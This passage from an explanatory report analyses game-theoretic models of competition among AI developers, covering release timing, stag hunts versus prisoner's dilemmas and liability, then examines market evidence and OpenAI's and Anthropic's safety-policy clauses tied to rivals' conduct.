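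Finally, safety might not slow developers down much. If precautions reduce capability by half as much in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the second team has to cut its safety twice as far to catch up, so the leader's safety doubles, from 0.4 to 0.8 in the first example. A smaller slowdown helps much less in Han and colleagues' short race. Even if unsafe developers are only 1% faster, they still reach the prize first and take all of it. Unsafe behavior therefore spreads at any risk up to 67%, although all developers would prefer safety at any risk above 1%. The dilemma disappears only when cutting safeguards brings no speed advantage, because the two developers then tie and share the prize.

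Whether a race puts a safeguard at risk therefore depends on what a developer gives up to use it. Delaying a release always means giving up time, and a developer that fears losing a short race has the most reason to skip the delay. Choi and colleagues directly study the decision whether to delay.

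## When does competition make firms release a risky model too early?

A developer with a new model can release it immediately or test it further first. Testing may reveal a danger, but in the meantime a rival may release its own model and win customers permanently. Choi and colleagues study this choice for two firms that already have a model. The firm that releases second still gets part of the market, whereas the loser of a race to build advanced AI may get nothing.

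### Release now or test first

The model has two periods. In the first, each firm either releases its AI or tests it privately. Releasing an AI reveals whether it is safe, because an unsafe one causes harm immediately. The firm then pays its liability and withdraws the AI. In the second period, a firm that chose to test decides whether to release, knowing its own test result and what happened to its rival.

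The outcome depends mainly on five quantities:

- λ is the chance that a firm's AI is unsafe.
- L is the firm's liability if it releases an unsafe AI. The scale is set so that a safe AI with the whole market to itself earns 1 per period.
- β is the accuracy of testing, meaning the chance that tests catch an unsafe AI. They never condemn a safe one.
- ρ is the correlation between the two firms' risks. At 0 the risks are independent, and at 1 both AIs are safe or both are unsafe. Developers use similar methods, so Choi and colleagues expect some correlation.
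- k is the first mover's share of the market in the second period, if its rival joins then. It lies between a half and 1.

Let the chance of being unsafe be 20%, the liability 5 and the correlation 0.5. (These figures are invented.) Testing is perfect, and both periods count equally. A firm that releases alone in the first period expects to earn

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2

in that period. Perfect tests would have told it everything that release does, so the only reason to accept this loss is a larger share of the market later. That larger share matters only if both AIs are safe, because otherwise the two firms never compete in the second period. The chance that both are safe is

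(1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ) = 0.64 + 0.08 = 0.72

so the expected gain from moving first is 0.72 × (k − 0.5). A firm with no rival has no such gain. It would expect 0.8 from waiting and 0.6 from releasing at once, so it would wait.

With a rival, the expected profit of each firm over both periods is:

| | k = 0.8 | k = 0.7 | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| It releases, rival waits | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
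| It waits, rival releases | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Both release | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

If the first mover keeps 80% of the market, each firm does better by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 0.46 instead of 0.44 if the rival waits, and 0.34 instead of 0.22 if the rival also releases early. Both firms therefore release early and get 0.34 each, when they could have had 0.44 each if both had waited. This is a race to the bottom by Choi and colleagues' definition.

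If the first mover keeps 70%, a firm that expects its rival to wait will also wait. But a firm that expects its rival to release should release too, since releasing yields 0.34 and waiting yields 0.30. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both firms wait and one where both release, and which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other. Choi and colleagues attribute early release in this case to fear of missing out. At 60%, waiting is better whatever the rival does. The outcome changes at shares of about 64% and 78%.

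### How much risk competition adds

In the example with k at 0.8, competition makes firms tolerate somewhat more risk, but only up to a limit. A firm with no rival would release immediately if the chance that its AI was unsafe were below about 17%, because early release would then make money from the start. With a rival, both firms release early at any risk up to about 20%, and fear of missing out can lead them to do so up to about 23%.

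The effect is much larger if the second period matters more, as it would if testing were short compared with the AI's commercial life. If the second period counts five times as much as the first, the two limits rise to about 31% and 40%, because a firm has more to lose by arriving late.

Correlation between the firms' risks also encourages early release. A first mover benefits from its head start only if both AIs turn out to be safe, which happens more often when their risks are correlated. With fully correlated risks, a first mover's share of just over 75% is enough to make both firms release early whatever they expect, compared with more than 81% when the risks are independent.

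Better tests do not necessarily end the race. If tests in the original example caught less than about 88% of unsafe AIs, the two firms would earn more by both releasing early than by both waiting, because release would reveal dangers that tests missed. Early release would then not be a race to the bottom from the firms' point of view. Even when tests are good enough that the two firms would earn more by both waiting, each may still be unwilling to wait.

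The fear of missing out rests on the questionable assumption that when both firms release, each pays only half the liability. Each also gets half the market, so each loses 0.1 in the first period instead of 0.2. Splitting the liability makes sense for harms that grow with the number of users, such as fraud, but less sense for a single disaster, since a criminal needs only one copy of a model to build a weapon. If each firm had to pay the full 5 for its own unsafe AI, neither would release early at k = 0.7. At k = 0.8, one firm would release early and the other would do better to wait.

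### When firms wait for each other

Competition can also make firms too slow to release. If the risks of their models are correlated, a firm can wait for its rival to release first and learn about its own model from what happens, while the rival bears the risk.

Suppose the risk is still 20% and the liability still 5, but the risks are fully correlated, tests catch 85% of unsafe AIs, and the first mover gets only 55% of the later market. If its rival waits, a firm gets 0.26 by waiting and 0.24 by releasing. If its rival releases, the firm gets 0.36 by waiting and 0.30 by releasing. Both firms therefore wait and get 0.26 each, although each would have got 0.30 if both had released. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

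A firm may delay release even when it can learn nothing about its own AI from its rival's experience. If the rival's AI is likely to fail and the head start is worth little, the firm can wait for the rival to leave and then have the market to itself.

In Choi and colleagues' general analysis, competition first makes firms release too early as the risk increases, then makes them wait too long. At high enough risk, they wait whether they compete or cooperate. But "too long" here is judged only by the firms' combined profit. Suppose consumers gain 3 for every 1 that a firm earns. In the example above, society would then also prefer early release if an unsafe AI did 20 units of damage. If it did more than about 22, society would prefer that firms wait, so their reluctance to go first would benefit everyone else.

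Developers can also learn from a release only if people can recover from any disaster the AI causes and the developer can withdraw it. A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own servers, but once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded.

### What liability can and cannot fix

When damage is 20 and the consumer gain is 3, the liability rule given earlier for a single developer sets liability at 20 / (1 + 3), or 5.

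Choi and colleagues find that with two firms, this rule makes the firms' combined interest match society's, but it doesn't make either firm act on that combined interest. In the first example, with k at 0.8, the liability of 5 is exactly what the rule requires, yet both firms release, even though society's total benefit is 2.7 if both release and 3.5 if both wait.

A court could respond by charging more. In that example, a liability above about 6.2 would make both firms wait, whatever each expected the other to do. But with imperfect tests, a higher charge would also discourage firms from releasing worthwhile AIs that had passed the tests. And no court can collect more than a company owns, so even the basic rule may be impossible to enforce fully for the largest disasters.

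Choi and colleagues instead recommend keeping liability at the level of the rule and weakening the other causes of the race. Public support for open-weight models would give customers alternatives and reduce the first mover's advantage. More computing power for academic researchers could diversify methods and so make risks less correlated. Where these measures are too weak, they see a case for direct regulation, such as the EU's AI Act. Their support for open-weight models is awkward because their analysis assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe AI.

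### How large is first-mover advantage in AI?

Choi and colleagues do not estimate k, which depends on how much extra business a head start brings and how long that business lasts. A developer's market share at one moment is not enough to estimate it. In the first example, the loss of 0.2 is worth accepting if the extra share is more than 0.2 / 0.72, or 28% of the market, for a period as long as the testing delay. If testing takes a month, that means 28 percentage points for one month or about 2.3 points for a year, so a small advantage could be enough if customers stay.

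No AI developer has held the technical lead for long recently. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines the results of many tests into an index of AI capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, and the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the lead changed hands 17 more times by June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

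The count exaggerates how often one company overtook another, because in some of the changes a developer replaced its own model. Four of the first five reasoning models to set a record on Epoch AI's list came from OpenAI. The gaps can also be too small to mean much. Epoch put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, each with an uncertainty range of more than ten points.

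Fast turnover makes any one lead less valuable, but it also makes delay more harmful to a developer. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a model held back for two months would arrive about 2.3 points further behind the frontier. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead from o1 by only 2 points. Two months of extra testing could therefore keep a model from ever taking the lead, though the developer's next model might.

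Business customers have moved quickly between AI suppliers. Ramp, which sells expense-management software, tracks which AI companies its customers pay. In April 2026, Anthropic passed OpenAI for the first time, with 34.4% of businesses paying Anthropic and 32.3% paying OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. Anthropic's share had quadrupled in a year. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52% of the customers using either company used both, and that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another supplier. Ramp's economist still doubted Anthropic's prospects, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

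But a challenger can grow without taking customers from the leader. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* found that OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing about 4% of their business customers a month, and concluded that OpenAI cancellations were not driving Anthropic's growth. At that rate, the average customer stays for about two years. If a month's head start won a developer 2 extra points of the market, and those customers left at 4% a month, the total gain would eventually equal holding 50 points for one month, well above the 28 needed in the example. This calculation probably overstates the first mover's gain, because a business that pays for both can move most of its work to a rival without cancelling.

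Evidence from usage data is also mixed. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of models. New models gained users quickly, and demand settled within a few weeks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew users from the previous Sonnet, with no obvious loss to other companies. Gemini 2.5 Pro was cheaper than Claude and scored higher on a coding test (72.9% against 60.4%), but people used it less. Limits on the free version explain some of that difference, and Fradkin could not tell whether Claude's users stayed out of habit or because it was better in ways the test didn't measure.

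OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing to switch than most, since the service offers easy switching. A wider study, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), found frequent turnover among the leading models and their developers. More firms were using several models, but most still did the bulk of their work with one. This looks more like firms trying out alternatives than permanently dividing their work among suppliers.

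*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) explains that switching between two models takes work even when their test scores are equal, because they may need different instructions to do the same job. A company that uses AI coding tools also has to set up permissions and connections to its other software. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes these obstacles as real but not insurmountable, especially when a cheaper model would save a lot of money.

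*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, provides the most useful evidence for a developer deciding when to release. It found that most users of most models soon left. The exceptions were groups of early users who had built their systems around the first model able to do a job they needed done. People who arrived later, when several models could do the job, left much faster.

A firm may gain little from releasing a slightly better model a few weeks before its rivals, but a great deal from being first with a new ability. Models with new abilities are also the ones whose dangers people understand least, so firms are probably most tempted to release early when testing would be most valuable.

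If developers' own models start to do much of the work of building the next ones, past turnover among leading developers would be a poor guide to how long future leads will last. A developer with a better model could use it to build the next one faster, so even a lead of a few weeks could grow and become decisive.

The rankings up to mid-2026 showed little sign that using AI for research helped the leading developer pull further ahead. If that feedback loop had been strong, leads should have lengthened, but they shortened from a year to a few weeks. This doesn't rule out a strong loop in the future, because AI was doing much less of the research for most of that period. Several developers might also speed up together, which would leave their order unstable.

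Even a strong loop gives a developer more reason to build a model early than to release it early, because the developer can use the model for its own research while still testing it for customers. Release helps indirectly, by bringing in revenue for more computing power and feedback from users. But a developer that expects its lead to grow may care less about being first to market, and the greater danger may then come from what it does with the model before releasing it.

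## Is the contest a prisoner's dilemma or another kind of rivalry?

In Choi and colleagues' model, the size of the first-mover advantage determines whether a firm will wait when it trusts its rival to wait. Arguments about whether developers could stop building the most dangerous AI also depend on what trust can achieve. Trust may be enough if the contest is a stag hunt, but if it is a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to stop is worth little without enforcement.

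### When building alone stops paying

Papenhausen (2026) argues in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* that the contest is probably a stag hunt. In the model, two companies or countries can each build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) or hold back. If neither builds, both get 0. If one builds and keeps control of its AI, it gains W and the other loses W. With probability p, it loses control and both lose D. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the probability of losing control is still p because only the winner's AI matters.

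A party that builds alone can expect

(1 − p)W − pD

This beats the 0 it would get from mutual restraint only if

p < W / (W + D)

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. With W at 1 and D at 9, each party expects the following on either side of it:

| | 5% risk of disaster | 20% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 0.5 | −1.0 |
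| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Its rival builds alone | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At a 5% risk, a party does better by building whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At a 20% risk, a party still does better by building if its rival is building (a payoff of −1.8, compared with −2.6 for holding back), but it does better by holding back if its rival holds back too.

The threshold depends heavily on how bad disaster is. If disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 1%. Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, had argued that mutual restraint can't work unless the chance of disaster is well above 50%. In this model, that claim holds only if disaster is no worse than winning is good.

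Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, had already made a version of the argument using three games. In the first, an ordinary arms race, weapons cost 1 to build, and a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other. In the second, everyone loses 10 if anyone builds. In the third, building has a 50% chance of destroying everything, which means a loss of 10 for everyone, and otherwise the payoffs are those of the arms race. The best choice in the third game is to copy the other side. If the other side doesn't build, building gives an expected −1 and not building gives 0. If the other side builds, building gives an expected −6 and not building gives −10.

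Grace's payoffs imply that building is always better at risks below 45% and never better above 90%. The lower threshold is far above Papenhausen's 10%, mainly because Grace treats extinction as no worse than losing to a rival. Grace warns that the numbers are made up, but the choice of numbers matters because people who agree on the game's structure can still disagree about whether a 20% risk is enough to stop a race.

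Katzke and Futerman (2025) reach a similar conclusion about states, and call the contest a "trust dilemma". *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) instead assumes that exactly one of two countries will certainly build AGI, so each can choose only whether to speed up by moving resources away from reducing risk. In this model, both countries tend to speed up when being first is worth more than the perceived risk. When being first is worth less than that risk, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable.

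### Building and cutting corners are different choices

Developers could face a stag hunt over whether to build superintelligence and a prisoner's dilemma over how carefully to build it. Suppose two developers are already building, with a 20% risk of disaster and the same W and D as before, and each can skip a test. If only one skips it, that developer's chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%. Each skipped test adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster.

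Each developer does better by skipping the test, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither skipped it. If neither skips it, each expects a payoff of −1.8. If only one skips it, that developer expects −1.73 and its rival −2.05. If both skip it, each expects −1.98. The two developers would, however, stop building if each were sure the other would stop too.

The dilemma disappears if the shortcut is dangerous enough. A skipped test that added two percentage points to the risk wouldn't be worth a 10-point gain in the chance of winning. But developers often face smaller choices, such as whether to shorten a test or delay a security upgrade, and each shortcut may add so little risk that it looks worthwhile. Papenhausen's argument therefore gives more hope for a treaty against building superintelligence than for everyday safeguards.

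### Disagreement, ambition and secrecy

In the table, both developers have the same estimate of the risk. Suppose instead that one puts it at 20% and the other at 5%. The optimist builds regardless of what the pessimist does. The pessimist knows this and builds too, because its expected payoff is −1.8 if it builds and −2.6 if it doesn't. One confident developer can therefore start a race among worried ones, much as the most reckless player sets the level of risk in Polborn's model.

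Papenhausen thinks most of the relevant leaders are worried enough to make restraint possible. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said only that it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis that it is "probably non-negligible". Those last two remarks are consistent with an estimate of either 2% or 20%. Grace reported in TIME in 2023 that nearly half of more than 550 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, which leaves about half who saw a smaller chance. People who think the risk is very high may also be less willing to run an AI company, so the leaders' estimates could be lower than the average.

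Developers might also want to win more than they fear disaster. One reader of Papenhausen's post objected that the winner could shape the whole future according to its own values, and that an executive might hope to live far longer with superintelligence than without it. If winning is twice as good as disaster is bad, building alone is worthwhile at any risk of disaster up to 67%. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials could similarly come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

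The public's payoffs differ from the developers'. As Grace points out, most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care a great deal. The relevant ratio of D to W is the decision-makers' own, which is probably lower than the one most voters would choose.

The model also treats the winner's gain as an equal loss to the other side. That fits a struggle for power better than a market in which customers benefit and the loser still has a business. If the loser loses only half as much as the winner gains, and disaster is still nine times as bad as winning is good, both sides prefer a race to mutual restraint when the risk of disaster is below about 2.7%. At such low risks, neither would want an agreement to hold back, although each would still prefer that its rival didn't build.

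Even when both parties would prefer restraint, each has to believe that the other will hold back. Building is worth (1 − p)W to a party whatever its rival does. It adds the expected cost of disaster, pD, only if the rival holds back, because a rival that builds has already created the danger. A party that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q should therefore do the same if

q > (1 − p)W / pD

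If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a developer facing a 50% risk of disaster needs only 11% confidence that its rival will cooperate for cooperation to be worthwhile. It needs 44% confidence at a 20% risk and 81% at a 12% risk. Just above the 10% threshold, cooperation is nearly as hard to achieve in a stag hunt as in a prisoner's dilemma.

Papenhausen notes that how bad losing is does not affect the threshold. It does affect how much trust restraint requires. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the confidence required at a 20% risk rises from 44% to 62%. Frightening stories about what a rival would do with superintelligence can therefore make restraint harder even if they don't change the type of game.

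Such confidence is hard to get when research is secret. According to Papenhausen, a treaty in a stag hunt wouldn't strictly need enforcement, but it would need verification. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any such treaty would be unstable because "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds some support for this worry. In its model, verification slows the race while the technology is developing, but adds instability near the end, when one party may be about to break away. The model also has a "suicide region", in which firms invest as fast as they can even though they expect to end up worse off, much as they do in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

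Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race. This would hardly matter in a prisoner's dilemma, where the opponent would race anyway. But in a stag hunt, a developer that races as a precaution may destroy the trust that would have made racing unnecessary.

### Could it pay to hold back alone?

Papenhausen assumes that a second builder adds no danger. In reply to a reader, Papenhausen accepts that if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster, holding back might be best even against a rival that builds. Suppose each AI independently has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If both parties build, the risk is 36% and each has an expected payoff of −3.24. A party that holds back while its rival builds has an expected payoff of −2.6, so it should hold back. Two developers' AIs would probably share some faults, in which case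 the second would add less danger than in this example.

Safety work can also help a rival. Grace describes a model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half the benefit of its safety work reaches the other side. In one example, AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the opponent puts everything into speed, and a side that puts everything into safety has no chance of being first. Putting everything into safety is still the better choice, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than the lost chance of winning.

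Giving safety research to a rival instead of racing only helps if the rival uses it, and a company's shareholders may not accept losing on purpose. Even so, "our rivals won't stop" is an incomplete argument for racing, because a developer also has to show that its own entry adds little danger and that its safety work wouldn't do more good in a rival's hands.

### What makes restraint easier

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that help companies cooperate on responsible development:

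- High trust: each company expects the others to cooperate.
- Shared upside: everyone gains a lot if all cooperate.
- Low exposure: a company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much.
- Low advantage: a company that defects alone doesn't gain much.
- Shared downside: everyone loses a lot if all defect.

The last four correspond to the four outcomes in a two-developer table. In the stag hunt version of that table, each developer gets 5 if both keep their safeguards and 3 if both cut them. If only one cuts, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Keeping safeguards makes sense only if a developer is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will keep them too. Changing any one of the four payoffs by 1 in favor of keeping safeguards lowers that threshold to one-half. For example, loyal customers might raise the payoff for keeping safeguards alone from 1 to 2.

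Among the leaders of frontier developers, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis acknowledged a large shared downside when they signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg did not sign it. A developer's exposure if a rival defects may be moderate, since many business customers pay more than one AI company and might keep both accounts through a short delay. The advantage from defecting alone is probably small for a routine upgrade and large for a model that can do something new. Trust between developers is the hardest factor to judge from outside, because executives have reasons to praise their own restraint and to doubt everyone else's.

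Companies can improve some of these conditions themselves. Askell and colleagues suggest correcting misconceptions about AI development, collaborating on shared research problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. Oversight builds trust by letting rivals check what a company is doing. None of this requires companies to stop competing over research or customers. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make the contest more like a game played only once, which weakens the incentive to cooperate.

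### How people behaved in an experimental race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people act in a race with *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online, put them in pairs, and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same moment. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each round also paid a small amount:

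| | Opponent plays Safe | Opponent plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Company plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company in front won a prize of 100, or the two companies split it if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A company that lost the race did not face this risk.

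In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, two companies that always play Safe get 59 each. Against an opponent that always plays Safe, a company that always plays Unsafe can expect only about 49. If it plays Unsafe just once, it wins by half a step with a 7% risk of a setback, and can expect about 103. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, it can expect about 99 by playing Unsafe once. The game discourages constant Unsafe play but strongly rewards a little of it, which may be why participants often played Unsafe even in the highest-risk group.

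Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. Participants played no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices. Domingos and Han added the group with a 10% maximum risk after seeing how the first participants behaved. The paper reports this group's results inconsistently. According to a figure caption, Unsafe play was more common at the two higher risks than at 10%, but the regressions and the discussion indicate the opposite.

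The more interesting results come from exploratory analyses, which researchers choose after seeing the data and are more likely to turn up patterns by chance. The main ones cover 2,888 choices by 338 participants. In one, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The link was weaker in the type of regression that Domingos and Han had registered in advance, and narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. That regression allows some pairs to be less safe than others throughout, so part of the apparent response to the opponent's last move may be a lasting difference between pairs.

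The evidence that falling behind leads to more Unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Only one of the four main regressions that include race position shows that being ahead significantly reduces Unsafe play, and only after a round in which both companies played Safe. In the two simplest regressions, the estimated effect of being ahead is a slight increase in Unsafe play. These results are weak evidence that a developer in second place would take more risks than the leader.

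The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less safe, because every participant had a rival and no group played alone for comparison. Setbacks hurt only the company that had taken the risk, so the game leaves out external harm. When both players chose Unsafe, they earned twice as much per round as when both chose Safe. Still, the link between opponents' choices suggests that participants cared what the other company had done. This is a reason to doubt the simplest prisoner's dilemma, in which a player cuts safeguards regardless of what its rival does.

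*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game with AI models as players and added races of three to five companies. Extra competitors had no consistent effect. Models that recalled the rules well sometimes failed to track the race or calculate their expected payoffs, so their choices are weak evidence of how real companies would reason.

### A few firms that watch one another

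In a strategic rivalry, a few parties watch and respond to one another's moves, which can sustain restraint without any goodwill. In the original two-developer table, each developer gets 5 if both keep their safeguards, 7 if it cuts alone, and 3 if both cut. If they play once, both cut. Suppose instead that they play every month, and each keeps its safeguards until it discovers that the other has cut, then cuts for good.

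A developer that cuts first gains 2 a month until its rival notices, and loses 2 a month from then on. If it values next month's profit at 98% of this month's, cutting pays only if the rival takes almost three years to notice. So restraint can last even though each month, taken alone, is a prisoner's dilemma.

Cooperation on safety is much more fragile when a developer can win the contest outright, as in Han and colleagues' model. With a 10% chance each month that somebody builds an AI that ends the contest, a developer gains by cutting safety work if its rival takes about half a year to notice.

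Visibility to rivals matters just as much. Rivals learn of a new release, a price cut or a change to a published safety policy within hours, but they may never learn that a developer gave its testers one week instead of three. Strategic rivalry should therefore protect visible safeguards better than hidden ones. However, visibility also lets rivals copy a cut in safeguards.

Differences between products reduce the pressure to respond to a rival's cut. In the original table, a developer that cut safeguards alone took 3 of the market's 10 from its rival. Suppose it would take only 0.5, because programmers who like one company's coding tools won't leave for a slightly newer model elsewhere. A developer that cut alone would then get 4.5 instead of 5. If its rival cut first, it would get 3.5 by keeping its safeguards and only 3 by matching the cut. Each developer would therefore keep its safeguards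 whatever its rival did. Some AI customers may be this loyal, since people in Fradkin's data used Claude more than the cheaper Gemini.

Large developers also compete in several markets, such as chatbots, coding tools and cloud computing. If one releases a risky model to win customers in one market, another can retaliate with lower prices in a second, which makes the risky release less attractive. But this deterrent works only if the companies have enough at stake in both markets. Google has many businesses where it could punish a rival or be punished, while Anthropic depends mostly on selling AI models.

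The conditions that help a few firms maintain safeguards would also help them keep prices high. An agreement to delay new models could protect the public from a dangerous release, but it could also shield the companies from competition. Askell and colleagues note that antitrust law exists partly to stop collusion that harms consumers, so developers may need to show regulators that the purpose of a shared delay is safety.

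### What a Chinese rival changes

An American developer might trust its American rivals to hold back but still expect a Chinese one to go ahead. In Papenhausen's model with a 20% risk, a party holds back only if it is at least 44% sure that its opponent will too. The model can be applied to several rivals by treating them as one opponent that holds back only if they all do. If the developer is 90% sure that the American companies will hold back and, independently, 40% sure that the Chinese ones will, the chance that they all will is 36%, so the developer builds. It would have held back if the American companies were its only rivals.

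How much this should count depends on how far behind the Chinese developers are. If they are six months behind, American companies could all delay by up to six months without losing the lead. Estimates of the gap often compare test scores, which don't translate directly into time. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a gap of 7 points would be six months and a gap of 2 points about seven weeks. The fall from 9% to 2% that Abiri cites uses a different measure and dates from 2025 or earlier, so we can't tell from it how much time American developers have now. The gap can also change, because followers learn from the models that leaders release and may slow down if the leaders do.

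Competition with China also justifies some decisions better than others. If the nearest Chinese developer is several months behind, two more weeks of testing won't put it ahead. A company that skips those two weeks is more likely to be worried about another American company, even if it tells Congress otherwise.

Grace argues that if America would slow down if not for China, then China could get a mutual slowdown by proposing one. Papenhausen sees a small sign of interest in a recent speech in which Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, but admits that the speech is hard for an outsider to interpret.

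### What rivals should do under each model

When one developer cuts its safeguards and others follow, they could be in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a strategic rivalry. A better test is how rivals respond when a developer slows down, as several did in 2026. If the rivals are certain that the slowdown is real, they should still take advantage of it in a prisoner's dilemma, but they should slow down too in a stag hunt.

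| Model | One developer cuts its safeguards | One developer slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, played once | Rivals cut too, or already have | Rivals keep going and take its customers |
| Stag hunt | Rivals lose confidence and cut too | Rivals slow down if they can verify it and trust the others to follow; otherwise they keep going |
| Strategic rivalry | Rivals match cuts that they can see and that cost them business, and ignore the rest | Rivals match it if they expect to gain from lasting restraint, and exploit it if they expect the contest to end soon |
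| Race to the top | Rivals keep their safeguards and win over its customers | Rivals add safeguards of their own if buyers or regulators reward the slower developer |
| No race over safeguards | Rivals don't respond | Rivals don't respond |

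## Have AI developers weakened their safeguards because of rivals?

If AI developers cut safeguards in response to their rivals' cuts, there should be an identifiable case of one developer dropping a safeguard because of another. Showing this requires evidence that the developer dropped the safeguard and would have kept it if its rivals had kept theirs.

As with labor laws, what developers promise and how they protect their models need separate checks, because a developer can weaken either without changing the other.

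It is harder to establish why a developer weakened a safeguard than to establish that it did. Companies seldom explain these decisions, and when they do, blaming rivals sounds better than saying they wanted the revenue. A developer that blames competition shows that its executives were thinking about rivals, but not that they would have kept the safeguard if they had none.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

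Several developers publish frontier safety policies, which state the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply if a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches the framework's High level in any of these areas until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If a model reaches the higher Critical level, the framework also requires safeguards during development.

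OpenAI then makes an exception. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in that area. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, and then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
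- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", and shares information to support this.

OpenAI argues that a careless rival raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This is sometimes right. If a criminal can get the same help from an unguarded model, a refusal from ChatGPT won't stop the crime.

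But the conditions would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards a lot. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to keep safeguards "at a level more protective", but doesn't say than what. The full document makes clear that the comparison is with the careless rival. Suppose safeguards run from 0 to 10, and OpenAI is at 8 when a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards of 2. OpenAI could go down to 3 and still satisfy this condition. Every other developer with the same clause could do the same, so they could all end up just above the careless rival, much as Polborn's cautious players end up matching the most reckless one.

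The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but each company judges only its own contribution. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the careless release raises the yearly chance of a serious attack from 1% to 5%, and each further developer that relaxes its safeguards adds 0.3 percentage points. Each might reasonably call its own addition too small to matter, but after five have relaxed their safeguards, the chance is 6.5%.

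The clause drew criticism within a day, including from Tegmark, according to Fortune (2025). Under a less noticed passage, which may matter more, OpenAI's internal safety group considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already pose and how well those companies protect them when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Rivals' conduct can therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI invoking the exception, and OpenAI is required to announce a change only if it invokes the exception.

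OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of the written exception that allows it to weaken safeguards because of a rival. In 2026 it published a separate governance document to meet Californian and European law, but it says the Preparedness Framework is still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The permission could even discourage rivals from cutting their safeguards, because OpenAI has more or less publicly threatened to do the same. But it would deter a rival only if that rival expected to lose business when OpenAI relaxed its own safeguards.

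### How Anthropic made delay depend on its lead

Anthropic once promised to pause training if it could not yet provide the security measures a model required, whether or not it was ahead of its rivals. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy it adopted in May 2025, the pause would cover any model at least as capable and last until the measures were in place. The measures were part of ASL-3, a set of safeguards Anthropic designed mainly for models that could help people with basic scientific training make weapons capable of mass harm.

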